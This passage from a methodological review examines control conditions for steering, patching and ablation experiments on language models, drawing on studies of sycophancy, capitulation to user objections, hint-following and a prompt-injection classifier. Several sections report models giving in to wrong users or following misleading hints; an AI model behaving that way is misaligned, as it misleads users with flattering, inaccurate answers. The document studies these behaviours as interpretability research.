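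Most of the learned vector's own effect depended on its sign. The vector raised the logit difference by 4.23 on average, and when Luo and colleagues reversed it, the logit difference fell by 3.90. Half the distance between those two results, 4.07, is the part that reverses with the sign, and only 0.17 stays the same either way. A loss of confidence would move the answer the same way under both signs, so it explains very little here. Despite the average gain, at least seven of the 128 questions moved the wrong way, since the seventh-lowest result was −1.5.

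Against the shuffled directions, the p-value was 5/321, or 0.016, which missed the threshold of 0.01. But the shuffled directions are not fully random. If all the pair differences were identical, flipping some of their signs would only shorten or reverse their average, and restoring its strength would give either the learned vector or its exact opposite. Real pair differences are only partly alike, so shuffling leaves part of the learned direction in place. The size of that part depends on how much of each difference lies along the average one, and adding more pairs does not reduce it.

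All four shuffled directions that beat the learned vector had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Across all the shuffled directions, the effect rose with the cosine (rank correlation 0.94). A vector that fails this test may still be specific to its feature, because the test partly compares the vector with itself. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines of the control directions along with the p-value.

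Some learned vectors passed the test in later experiments, which used 999 directions of each type. A vector for continuing English text in French beat all of these directions in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. For these tests, Luo and colleagues shuffled differently, with equal numbers of positive and negative signs in every block of 16 pairs.

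Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the anti-sycophancy vector had 73% of its effect, well above the 95th percentile for random directions drawn from the whole space. A vector can therefore pass the usual baseline even if it points in a largely different direction from the anti-sycophancy vector, which is another reason not to treat a vector that passes as the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

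### Seven behaviours that cleared the baseline

Raj's experiments are the broadest in which learned directions outperformed random ones. Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from refusal, hallucination, sycophancy and four other behaviours. He chose the layer and strength that worked best on a validation set without reducing the models' general abilities too much, then tested the resulting 109 settings, unchanged, on new questions. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 14.4).

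At each setting, he then tried 20 random directions of each of three types:

| Random directions | Average gain, in percentage points | Settings in which the learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of random gains |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.1 | 96.3% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 | 72.5% |
| Same disruption of other behaviours | 0.3 | 84.4% |

Random directions push some answers up and others down, so their average would be near zero even if each one had a large effect. The near-zero averages are therefore weak evidence that random directions do little. The last column accounts for this. Beating the 97.5th percentile of only 20 directions means beating all of them or all but one. A meaningless vector would do that in about 5% to 10% of settings, so even 72.5% is far above chance. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because 20 directions are too few for a precise significance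 test at each setting.

Shuffled labels were again the hardest control, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, where the learned vector passed it in only 53.1% of settings. His shuffled vectors probably kept part of the learned direction, as those in *SteerCheck* did, and he scaled them back up to the learned vector's length. He matched disruption on 48 prompts about the six other behaviours, accepting a difference of up to 10%. He achieved a match for 94.7% of the random directions overall but for only 82.0% in Mistral 7B.

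The comparison favored the learned vectors, because Raj chose the layers and strengths that suited them and used the same ones for the random directions, which might have done better with different settings. This selection hardly inflated the learned vectors' measured gains, however, since they averaged 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones.

The difference in scoring also explains some of the contrast with the cognitive-bias study. Raj measured the probability of one answer relative to the other and counted a fall as success when he steered away from a behaviour. A disturbance that brought every answer closer to 50% would therefore count as a gain when steering one way and a loss when steering the other, and these would roughly cancel. In the bias experiments, a model that stopped giving usable answers could score as improved every time.

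### Learned directions with the wrong meaning

A comparison with random directions tests whether the learned direction has a larger effect than a meaningless one. It doesn't test what the learned direction means, so a direction that simply makes the model say "yes" will pass. For example, if a supposed truth vector in Llama 2 7B pointed exactly along the direction that most increases "yes", it might raise the logit difference by 3. A random vector of the same length would typically have a component along that direction only 1/64 as large, and would move the logit difference by about 0.05. Testing more random directions would make the p-value smaller but wouldn't reveal that the supposed truth vector only promotes "yes".

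A vector that pushes towards a letter can also have a far larger effect than random ones. Gao and colleagues' vector for social norms did so under the original lettering, although most of its effect followed the letters. Reversing a vector's sign can reveal a loss of confidence, but it can't distinguish a push towards a letter from the effect of the feature, because both reverse with the vector.

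Luo and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their anti-sycophancy vectors, which should help a model contradict a user who is wrong. To test this, they wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user gave the wrong answer and one in which the user gave the right one. They tried the vectors in Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model both by its choice between complete answers and by the likelihood of correct and incorrect continuations.

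The score for the true answer rose in all four cases when the user was wrong, but fell in three of them when the user was right. Luo and colleagues point out that this pattern fits a general tendency to oppose the user better than it fits a preference for facts. Random directions could not have revealed this, because they have no such tendency. Revealing it required a question on which opposing the user and telling the truth lead to different answers.

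The results were different for written replies. Three human raters found that steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points, which could be chance, even though its choice between complete answers was the only one of the four measures that had not fallen when the user was right.

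Vectors learned for other features are a stricter control than random directions, because they come from the same procedure and may contain the same unwanted push. In the cognitive-bias study, these vectors worked almost as well as the intended one. Raj steered each behaviour with the vectors for the six others and found much smaller effects. The average change, in either direction, was 3.6 percentage points at about 42% of the models' depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the six other depths he tested. He set the steering strength differently in this experiment, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 12.4 points for the matching vectors. But if all seven vectors shared a strong push towards agreement, they should have moved the other behaviours much further.

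## Patching: does the answer depend on what was copied in?

Random directions test whether a steering vector does more than disturb the model. Patching needs a similar test, because overwriting part of a run can change the answer whatever the new content is. The natural control is to patch in an activation from an unrelated run. If that moves the answer just as far, the answer did not depend on what the researcher copied in.

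A patch without the relevant information can flip a two-way answer by damaging the run, so that the model can't use the question and gives its default answer. It can also flip the answer by copying a finished one. Near the top of the model, the activation at the last token already encodes the word that the donor run is about to produce, so patching it in makes the other run produce the same word without copying the feature that led to it.

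### How an unrelated donor can score 0.4

Researchers usually report a patch's recovery, R, which is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

R = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_donor − D_base)

D_base is the logit difference in the receiving run before the patch, D_patched is its value after the patch, and D_donor is the logit difference in the donor run. An R of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, an R of 1 means it now matches the donor's, and a negative R means it moved away from the donor's.

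Suppose a model answers "no" to "Is Lyon in Italy?" (D = −4) and "yes" to "Is Milan in Italy?" (D = +4). A researcher copies an activation from the Milan run into the Lyon run, and D rises to −0.8:

R = (−0.8 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 3.2 / 8 = 0.4

Suppose an activation from a soup recipe, copied into the same place, also brings D to −0.8. Measured against the same gap, it also scores 0.4, although the recipe contains nothing about Italy. Both patches have only shrunk the model's preference to a fifth of its size, so k is 0.2 in D′ = kD + b + e. The score of 0.4 therefore doesn't show that the first activation carries 40% of the model's information about the city's country.

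The score that damage alone can produce depends on where zero lies between the two runs. If the donor run were at +1 instead of +4, wiping out the preference would score 0.8 rather than 0.5. A damaged run can also end away from zero. If the model leans towards "yes" whenever it can't use the question, and ends at +2, the recipe flips the answer and scores 0.75. Patching in the opposite direction exposes this lean, because the Milan run would also end at +2, giving an R of only 0.25 and no flip.

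The recipe cannot show whether the patch merely copied an answer, because the recipe doesn't contain a copied answer. Testing for this requires a donor that gives the same answer for another reason, such as "Is Oslo in Norway?". If this donor also changes the answer about Lyon to "yes", the patch did not need to carry information about Italy to have that effect.

### Donors whose condition and answer disagree

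In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) built donors that separate a condition from the answer it leads to. Their models followed a rule that assigns "dog" to numbers above 5 and "cat" to all others. Each prompt gave the rule, eight examples and a new number. The researchers copied each donor's whole activation at the last token, one layer at a time, into a run with a number above 5, where the answer was "dog". Some donors used a swapped rule, which assigns "cat" to numbers above 5.

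| Donor | Donor's answer | If the patch carries the condition | If it carries the answer word | Flips at layer 22 | Flips at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number not above 5 | cat | "cat" | "cat" | 100% | at least 97% |
| Swapped rule, number above 5 | cat | stays "dog" | "cat" | 0% | 99% |
| Swapped rule, number not above 5 | dog | "cat" | stays "dog" | at least 97% | 0% |

The flip rates are for English prompts on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. At layer 22, the patch carries whether the condition holds, and at layer 23 it carries the answer word. A study with only the same-rule donor would have missed this difference, because it would have found nearly perfect flips at both layers.

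The last row is especially convincing because both runs would have answered "dog" but the patched run answers "cat", so the patch cannot have copied a finished answer. Flips can still be counted for this donor, but R is useless because its formula divides by the difference between D_donor and D_base, which is almost zero.

Counting flips can also mislead when a patch badly disrupts the run. Suppose the patched model gives "dog" 2%, "cat" 3% and other words the remaining 95%. Comparing only the two answers would count this as a flip to "cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore used a probability-mass gate, counting a flip only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the probability, the same threshold that Laubrock used for prompts. With this gate, random vectors of matching size produced flips about 2% of the time.

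The gate cannot detect damage that leaves the model answering "dog" or "cat" but unable to pick the right one. To test for this, the researchers patched in the activation from an unrelated item in the base set, which flipped the answer about 4% of the time. By their definition, the number in a base item is always above 5, so this patch should change the answer only if replacing the activation itself does damage. They also patched in both directions, and a fixed bias towards one word would not have produced the effect in both.

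The effect of the condition met criteria the researchers had fixed in advance in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages. The exception was Qwen3 8B in Tamil, which had a flip rate of 57% at the layer their rule selected, below the required 60%, but passed at another layer. The effect also held with other answer words, such as "block" and "allow", and with two-token answers.

The remaining alternative is that the patch carries the number itself, which the receiving run then compares with 5. Thavarasa and Sukumar argue against this because patches at the number's own position stop having any effect by layer 20, and because a learned truth direction alone recovers 0.67 of the gap, compared with 0.03 for a random one. They acknowledge that patching between rules with different thresholds would settle the question, but they did not run that test. For example, 4 satisfies "greater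 than 3" but not "greater than 5". If patching its activation from a run with the first rule into a run with the second made the model say "dog", that would show that the patch carries the truth value and not the number.

Their second claim was about the later step that turns the condition into a word. They trained a small set of directions to swap "dog" and "cat", and the swap worked on every new test item in all three models. Applied to "fox" and "owl", the same directions flipped at most 1.3% of answers. In Gemma 3 4B, the directions still worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the answers were still "dog" and "cat". The mechanism was therefore tied to those two words, although it had looked like a general one for choosing an answer.

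### One prompt with two opposite donors

Damage pushes a given prompt towards the same default answer whatever was copied in, so it cannot explain a patch whose result changes to match the donor prompt. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used three-word lists made from two unrelated words, where the last word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The receiving prompt had only two words and no examples, so nothing in it indicated which rule applied. Each donor prompt had ten examples of one rule and ended with the same two words.

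Patching 16 of Gemma 2 2B's 208 attention heads from an ABA donor raised the share of answers that followed ABA from 1% to 56%. Patching the same heads from an ABB donor raised the share that followed ABB from 7.5% to 72.5%. Patching random heads left both rates practically unchanged, at 0.5% and 8.5%.

However, the model was about to output the right word in the donor runs, so a copied answer could also explain this result. Wessel argues against this because the heads that retrieve the final word achieved only 17.5% on ABA by themselves. The argument is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where those heads alone achieved 48%, more than the 35.5% for the heads that seem to carry the rule.

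Donors with the same rule but entirely different words give a better test, since they cannot supply the missing word. When only the rule heads were patched, the effect in Gemma on ABA was 23% with these donors and 31% with donors whose words matched. In Llama the two kinds of donor worked about equally well, at 38.5% and 35.5%. In Qwen3 4B, using different words reduced the effect on ABB from 51.5% to 26.5%. Part of the patch's effect therefore comes from an abstract rule in all three models, and in Gemma and Qwen another part depends on the words.

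### Donors from other items

A foreign donor can also move the answer the wrong way. This happened in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026), a study modelled on the Stroop test, in which people must name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. Wang gave models prompts such as "In this game, small means big" and asked for a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the word's ordinary meaning favours "tiny". For comparison, Wang replaced "small" with a neutral word like "item" and kept the same two answers. In all 11 models tested, the familiar word weakened the average preference for the right answer.

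In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning and the later mention of the word in the question. Mean recovery was between 0.92 and 1.06. When all three activations came from another item's neutral prompt, mean recovery was between −0.58 and −4.16, and all 50 random pairings of items in each model gave recovery below zero. This control showed that recovery depends on the content of the donor prompt.

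The raw logits show how a less careful measure could have missed this. These are the average changes in two of the models:

| Model and donor | Right answer | Familiar wrong answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, same item | −1.39 | −3.13 | +1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, another item | −12.68 | −5.41 | −7.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B, same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B, another item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |

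Every patch lowered the familiar wrong answer, and the foreign donors lowered it more. But the foreign donors failed because they lowered the right answer even further. Anyone who measured only the wrong answer would have concluded that foreign donors work better.

The most negative recovery was −4.16 in Qwen2.5, partly because recovery is divided by the original gap, which was less than 2 logits in that model. A fall of 7 logits therefore counts as four times the gap. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B fell further, by 8.3 logits, but its recovery was only −2.27 because its gap was larger.

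Recovery near 1 is also not very surprising, because the neutral and conflicting prompts differ only in the familiar word. Replacing that word's activations early in the model is close to replacing the word. Patching the activation at the new meaning is a stricter test, because "big" appears there in both prompts. Wang kept the other two activations matched and took only this one from another item. Recovery fell in all 142 tested cases and was negative on average in every model.

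These foreign donors were not neutral, though, because an activation from an item that defines "hot" as "cold" probably brings "cold" with it, which would make "big" less likely. Wang notes that a donor with the same new meaning but a different defined word would show whether the activation carries the link between the two words or only the meaning.

### The same patch when the constraint is gone

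When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking and overlook that the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 100 scenarios with such a hidden constraint. For each scenario, they wrote one version that states the constraint and another in which it no longer applies. A model that always favours the cautious answer does well only when the constraint applies. Llama 4, for example, was right 79% of the time when the constraint applied and 51% when it didn't.

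A patch could create the same lean. Li and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the version that states the constraint, and set two requirements in advance. The patch had to move the answer by more than 1 logit where the constraint applied but was unstated, and by no more than 1 logit where it was absent. They measured the gap between the correct answer and the tempting shortcut:

| Model | Constraint present | Constraint removed |
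|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +1.40 → +7.78 | +1.66 → +0.82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.49 → +0.42 | +0.05 → +0.07 |

Qwen3 14B passed this test, as the patch moved the answer by 6.38 logits with the constraint and by only 0.84 without it, although both kinds of prompt had started about equally far from an even choice. A general push towards one answer, or a copied "drive", should have moved both by similar amounts. These are averages, so large shifts in opposite directions on individual scenarios could cancel. The paper mentions a control with shuffled donors but gives no result for it. That control would show whether the patch carries this particular constraint or only the fact that the prompt stated one.

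Prompt instructions failed a similar test. Asking ten models to list the preconditions before answering raised accuracy by about 4 points on average where the constraint applied and lowered it by about 40 points where it did not.

In GPT-OSS 20B, the patch had no effect on either kind of prompt, but a probe could tell from the activations with 88% accuracy whether the constraint applied. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents the constraint but doesn't use it. That conclusion is less secure than the positive result for Qwen, because they report how far the patch moved the answer but not the donor run's own gap, which leaves R unknown. If stating the constraint barely changed the donor's gap at that token, there was little to copy. Both gaps started near zero, as they might if the model was not yet about to give either answer, and a probability-mass gate would have detected this.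 The model evidently can use the constraint, since its written answers were right 94.1% of the time when the prompt stated it and 76.5% when it did not.

### Selected heads against random heads

In some experiments, the model's default is the answer that the patch should restore. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) collected multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly until the prompt hinted at a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". They reset selected attention heads, at the last token, to their outputs on the same question without the hint. Any disturbance that weakened the hint's effect could bring the correct answer back, so they also reset random sets of heads.

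In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the eight most effective heads undid 69% to 92% of the changed answers, pooled over four types of hint. Random sets of eight undid at most 8%. In the two models tested, heads chosen without one type of hint still undid 60% to 98% of the changes caused by that type, so the effect is not specific to the hints used to choose the heads.

The effect also held in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely answers correctly in chat format. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question made the model much more likely to follow hints. Resetting six heads undid 53% of the changed answers with these turns in the prompt, and 60% when three multiple-choice examples replaced them. Resetting random sets of six heads undid 2% and 1% on average, respectively, and never more than 7%.

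Gupta and colleagues call three of the six heads "readers" because they attend mainly to the hinted letter. They call the other three "writers". The writers alone undid 48% and 54% of the changes, while the readers alone undid 2% and 3%, about the same as random heads. In Gemma 2 2B, resetting three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, and resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed 10. With the writers held fixed, these counts fell to 1 and 3. The writers evidently pass on the effects of other heads too, so the results do not establish a special path from readers to writers.

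Patching random heads as a control also can't distinguish between removing the hint's influence and supplying the correct letter, which the donor run was about to give. Tests without letters suggest that letters matter a great deal. When the model had to answer with an option's text and the hint also gave text, the patch reversed 20% of changed answers in Gemma 2 2B and 15% in Llama, compared with 3.7% and 0.3% for random heads. On open trivia questions, it reversed 15.6% in Gemma and 7.1% in Llama, the latter barely more than the best random set (5.4%).

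A random set can also contain the component under study. Gupta and colleagues compared two models before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made them more responsive to hints. They ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the effect of hints 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, a fraction calculated the same way as R. In one of the models, Tulu 3 8B, some random sets of six layers moved it just as far, by 63% to 74%. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. The researchers then drew new random sets that excluded the layers they had already identified, and the effect moved less than 30% of the way in all 80 tests. They set the rules for this second round before running it, but after seeing why the first had failed.

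### A readout with its own default

Researchers can also copy activations into a different model, such as an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about them. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) used one to investigate whether Qwen3 8B settles on an answer to the car-wash question before writing it. Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies.

Jo asked the oracle, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" A question like this forces a choice even when the activation contains no relevant information. To find the oracle's default, Jo inserted activations from eight unrelated prompts about subjects such as philosophy and recipes. The oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear answers, or 83%. Jo therefore treated "drive" readings as weak evidence, since activations with no relevant information would usually produce them too. A "walk" reading is stronger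 evidence because it goes against the default.

When given activations from just before Qwen wrote its answer, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies (68%), compared with 17% for the unrelated prompts. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0007), so the oracle's default doesn't explain these readings. But the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the activations included the written answer "walk", the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 cases with the forced choice, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model was going to give.

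The readings did not follow Qwen's eventual answer. The oracle output "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that went on to recommend walking, and for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo suggests that Qwen initially favours walking and sometimes switches to driving while reasoning. But the oracle could also be responding to the topic of a short trip, which all 22 replies share and the unrelated prompts lack. Most of the activations came from passages that mentioned both walking and driving, and the oracle still mostly output "walk" for these. That makes simple word-matching unlikely but doesn't rule out a response to the topic. Asking the same question about a car wash 10 kilometres away would keep the topic and most of the words while making "drive" the obvious answer.

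## Ablation: a lost ability or a default answer

Ablation removes part of a model's computation without copying anything in from another run. If the model then does worse, researchers often conclude that the removed part was doing the task. But a model that can no longer use the information in a question still gives an answer, and on a two-way question that default answer will often be right.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and on 90% of those whose answer is "no". After an ablation, it always says "no":

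| Questions tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" questions | 90% | 0% |
| Only "no" questions | 90% | 100% |
| One-fifth "yes", four-fifths "no" | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 50% |

Researchers could report a destroyed ability, an improvement or a modest loss from the same ablation, depending on which questions they tested. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "yes" questions and the accuracy on "no" questions, so any model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

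Balanced accuracy doesn't show which answer a model tends to give. Dong and colleagues describe two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 at deciding when to call a tool. Gemma 2 9B rarely called it, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Readers can see this difference only if a paper reports accuracy separately for examples that need the tool and examples that don't.

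A model that scores 50% may still distinguish the two kinds of question, as the one that accepted every logical conclusion did. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on "yes" questions and −3 on "no" questions. One ablation subtracts 5 from both, which gives −2 and −8, and another sets both to −2. Both ablated models always answer "no", but the first still separates the two kinds of question by 6 logits, so adding 5 back would restore every answer. Adding a constant can't restore the second model's answers, because its logit difference is the same for both kinds of question.

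The ablation method can itself create such a push. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes an attention head's output as an average plus a part that varies with the input. Setting the output to zero removes both, while replacing it with its average removes only the varying part. If a head adds 2 logits to "yes" on every question, it carries no information about the answer, but zeroing it makes the model more likely to say "no".

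### Signs of a default in published ablations

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether logical expressions were true or false, then replaced 8 to 64 attention heads with their averages. They chose the heads by the role each seemed to play. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.2% before the ablation and 55.0% to 55.2% afterwards, almost regardless of which roles they targeted or how many heads they replaced. When the facts came after the expression, its score fell from 69.2% to 58.4% every time.

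Different ablations produced the same score so often that the model was probably giving the same answer to every question. Mistral 7B fell from 99.4% to 41.2%, which is worse than guessing, but a model that always gave the less common answer would also score below 50%. Chen and colleagues describe Llama as saturated and Mistral as sensitive to any ablation, even of random heads. Counting the "True" answers would show whether both models were just giving a default answer.

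A smaller shift appears in a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a chatbot. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, tested it on 30,000 prompts, about two-thirds of them harmless. Removing the six heads that contributed most to correct detections made the classifier miss 257 more attacks, roughly 3% of the total, but corrected 50 false alarms. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

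Bouger and colleagues suggest that the removed heads may sometimes have reinforced competing signals. A push towards answering "harmless" would also explain the change in both numbers. In one test, removing heads chosen for their role in recognising harmless prompts had nearly the same effect, losing 273 detections and correcting 47 false alarms.

A return to the default can also be good evidence. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes models that learn from examples to add one to every sum, so that 3 + 3 becomes 7. Ablating selected heads reduced these altered answers to 0% and raised ordinary answers such as 6 to 100%. The result was the same whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, with averages or by a third method. The ordinary answer differs from sum to sum, so the ablation must have removed the extra step while leaving the model able to add.

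### A head ablation that removed the wrong thing

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang removed single heads from GPT-2 small, which has 144. The model read four words followed by a repeat of the first three, and had to supply the fourth. Huang selected heads using 100 of these lists and tested those heads on another 100.

Which heads seemed important depended on where the code set the numbers to zero. Each layer places its heads' outputs side by side, then mixes them with a matrix. Existing code that Huang audited zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, when every number in it could contain contributions from all 12 heads in the layer. Huang's corrected version zeroed the slice before the mixing. Across the 144 heads, the effects the two versions measured had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.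 In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

Accuracy was a poor measure of the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 completed 99.5% of the lists correctly, so removing a head could make it much less confident without changing an answer. On a control task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, it scored 0%, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer. This averaged −0.83 for the lists, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 for the sums, or about 0.06%.

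Removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability on new lists by 0.412 on average, which would reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads. Their average effects were 0.029 and 0.051, respectively, and no set had as large an effect as the selected five (p = 0.001 in both comparisons).

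The same heads also affected the sums. Their effect on the lists was only 0.139 larger, so their effect on the sums was about 0.273, or two-thirds of their effect on the lists. Some random sets of heads favoured the lists by at least that margin (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the margin shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that the heads matter for the lists but that the evidence doesn't show they are specific to that task.

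In DistilGPT2 the selected heads did pass the test for specificity. Their effect on the lists was 0.586, which was 0.492 more than their effect on the sums (p = 0.001). But the sums are an awkward control because neither model can do them. A lower probability for the right sum might only mean that the model is less likely to write a number. A task that the models can partly do would be a better comparison.

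### What random heads and directions control for

Random heads used as a control should disturb the model about as much as the components under test, and the same is true of random directions. Four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect all later layers, so drawing other heads from the same layers was an important check. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) takes the same precaution in an image model, with ten draws.

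In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave people and models everyday problems with two possible answers, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when someone turns on the stove. In Gemma 4 12B, they compared heads that responded to incidental content, such as a painting instead of a mountain, with heads that responded to the relation being tested, such as north instead of south. Removing the content heads reduced the match between the model's results and human accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing the relation heads reduced it less. They did not match the random heads to the other heads by layer.

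Studdiford and Lupyan measured this match as a correlation across problems, which a uniform loss of confidence would not change, so a general weakening of the model's preferences is a harder way to explain their result. But the content heads tended to be in earlier layers than the relation heads, and the random heads came from anywhere in the model, so the heads' locations could explain part of the difference.

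Random directions can be a weak control in ablation too, because removing one barely changes an activation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a random direction left the behaviour under study at 19 and 23 cases out of 50, compared with 21 and 23 without ablation, although the wording changed in 42 and 44 of the 50 replies. The changed wording shows that the random ablation had some effect, but not that it disturbed the model as much as ablating the learned direction did, since a slight change in one early word can alter the rest of a reply.

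### Removing a direction for giving in to users

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used as their control a direction they had already rejected. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models trivia questions and then objected to the answers by expressing doubt, citing an expert, sounding upset or appealing to what others think. To find a direction for giving in, they compared activations from when the model switched to a wrong answer with those from when it kept the right one on the same question.

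They accepted a direction only if it ranked switches above non-switches with a score of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the fit, where guessing gives 0.5. It also had to beat directions made from shuffled labels. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters passed. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models:

| Model | Ranking score | Switches to a wrong answer before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
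|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 (rejected) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 (accepted) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 (accepted) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

If removing any direction made a model less likely to switch, removing the rejected one should have done so too. Aamir and Bin Adil found no significant effect when they removed it, and conclude that the ablation removed something specific in Qwen2.5 7B. The control is too weak to support that conclusion, because its interval includes an equally large effect (−4.8) and it comes from a different model. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5 7B would be a more direct test. They also argue that a better ranking score predicts a larger effect, but the model with the middle score showed the least reduction.

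The ablation was already active when the models gave their first answers, so Aamir and Bin Adil compared only questions that a model answered correctly both with and without it. Otherwise, an ablation could appear to make a model less likely to switch answers by changing which questions counted. Suppose a model switches its answer after an objection on 10% of 80 easy questions and 50% of 20 hard ones, or 18% overall. An ablation that made its first answers to the 20 hard questions wrong would remove them from the count and lower the rate to 10%, even if the model responded to objections as before.

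This restriction leaves open the possibility that the ablation made Qwen2.5 7B keep any answer, right or wrong, as Lee's steering vector did in Qwen3 4B. Before the ablation, the model changed its answer after objections at similar rates, correcting 19.4% of its wrong answers and abandoning 18.3% of its right ones. If the ablation reduced both rates, it made the model less likely to change its answers in general. Testing the ablated model on questions where its first answer was wrong would show whether this happened.

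Aamir and Bin Adil also list five problems that can change such results:

- **Numerical precision.** Running a model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed the verdict on 10% to 12% of conversations, a larger share than the 4.8-point effect.
- **Withdrawn answers.** A model can drop its answer without giving another. Counting these cases as giving in reversed a comparison between two kinds of objection in Qwen2.5 1.5B, although the reversed result was not statistically significant.
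- **Replies to the wrong point.** Told that its friends disagree, a model may reply that it has no friends. Between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals were of this kind.
- **Faulty text generation.** The software needed for the ablation made Llama 3.1 8B repeat itself in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the usual software. This happened equally often with and without the ablation, so it should not have favoured either condition.
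- **Thresholds for single heads.** A cut-off based on the mean and standard deviation of shuffled results rejected the best head in Qwen2.5 7B, although that head beat the threshold corrected for testing 784 heads.

### Ablation as a check on steering

Researchers can also steer a model while removing other directions, to see what the steering depends on. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They steered the models towards and away from risk, and measured the models' choices in two gambling tasks and their answers to two questionnaires about themselves.

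They suspected that some vectors worked through simpler habits, such as choosing large numbers. In one task, where turning over more cards is riskier, the vector came from instructions that included "Flip as many cards as possible". A vector made from instructions to turn over many or few cards, with no mention of risk, moved the choices in that task further (2.9 against 1.9).

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore made twelve directions for such habits, covering large quantities, numerals, rating formats and agreement with questionnaire statements. They first subtracted these directions from the steering vectors. The vectors made from task instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices, and this remaining effect was no clearer than that of random directions. Vectors made from the models' own choices kept 74%, so habits explained much less of their effect. On the questionnaires, the three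 types of vector that worked kept about 65%.

Next they left the vectors whole and removed the twelve directions from the model's activations at every layer and position. The median effect on the questionnaires was −0.11 times its original size, so steering had almost no effect or a slightly reversed one. When they removed twelve random directions instead, the median was 0.99. One vector made from the model's choices kept about half of its effect on the questionnaires, but that effect had been weak from the start.

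Kocielnik and colleagues caution that removing the twelve directions changed the models' answers even without steering. The steering may have stopped working because the models could no longer turn their internal state into a rating. If so, the result would not show that the vectors had depended on answering habits instead of risk.

Their measure removes only part of this problem. They define the effect of steering as the difference between the answers with the vector added (D₊) and subtracted (D₋). If the ablation multiplies both by k and adds a push b, then

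(kD₊ + b) − (kD₋ + b) = k(D₊ − D₋)

The push cancels out, but the loss of responsiveness remains. If k is near zero, any vector will seem to lose its effect, whatever it represents.

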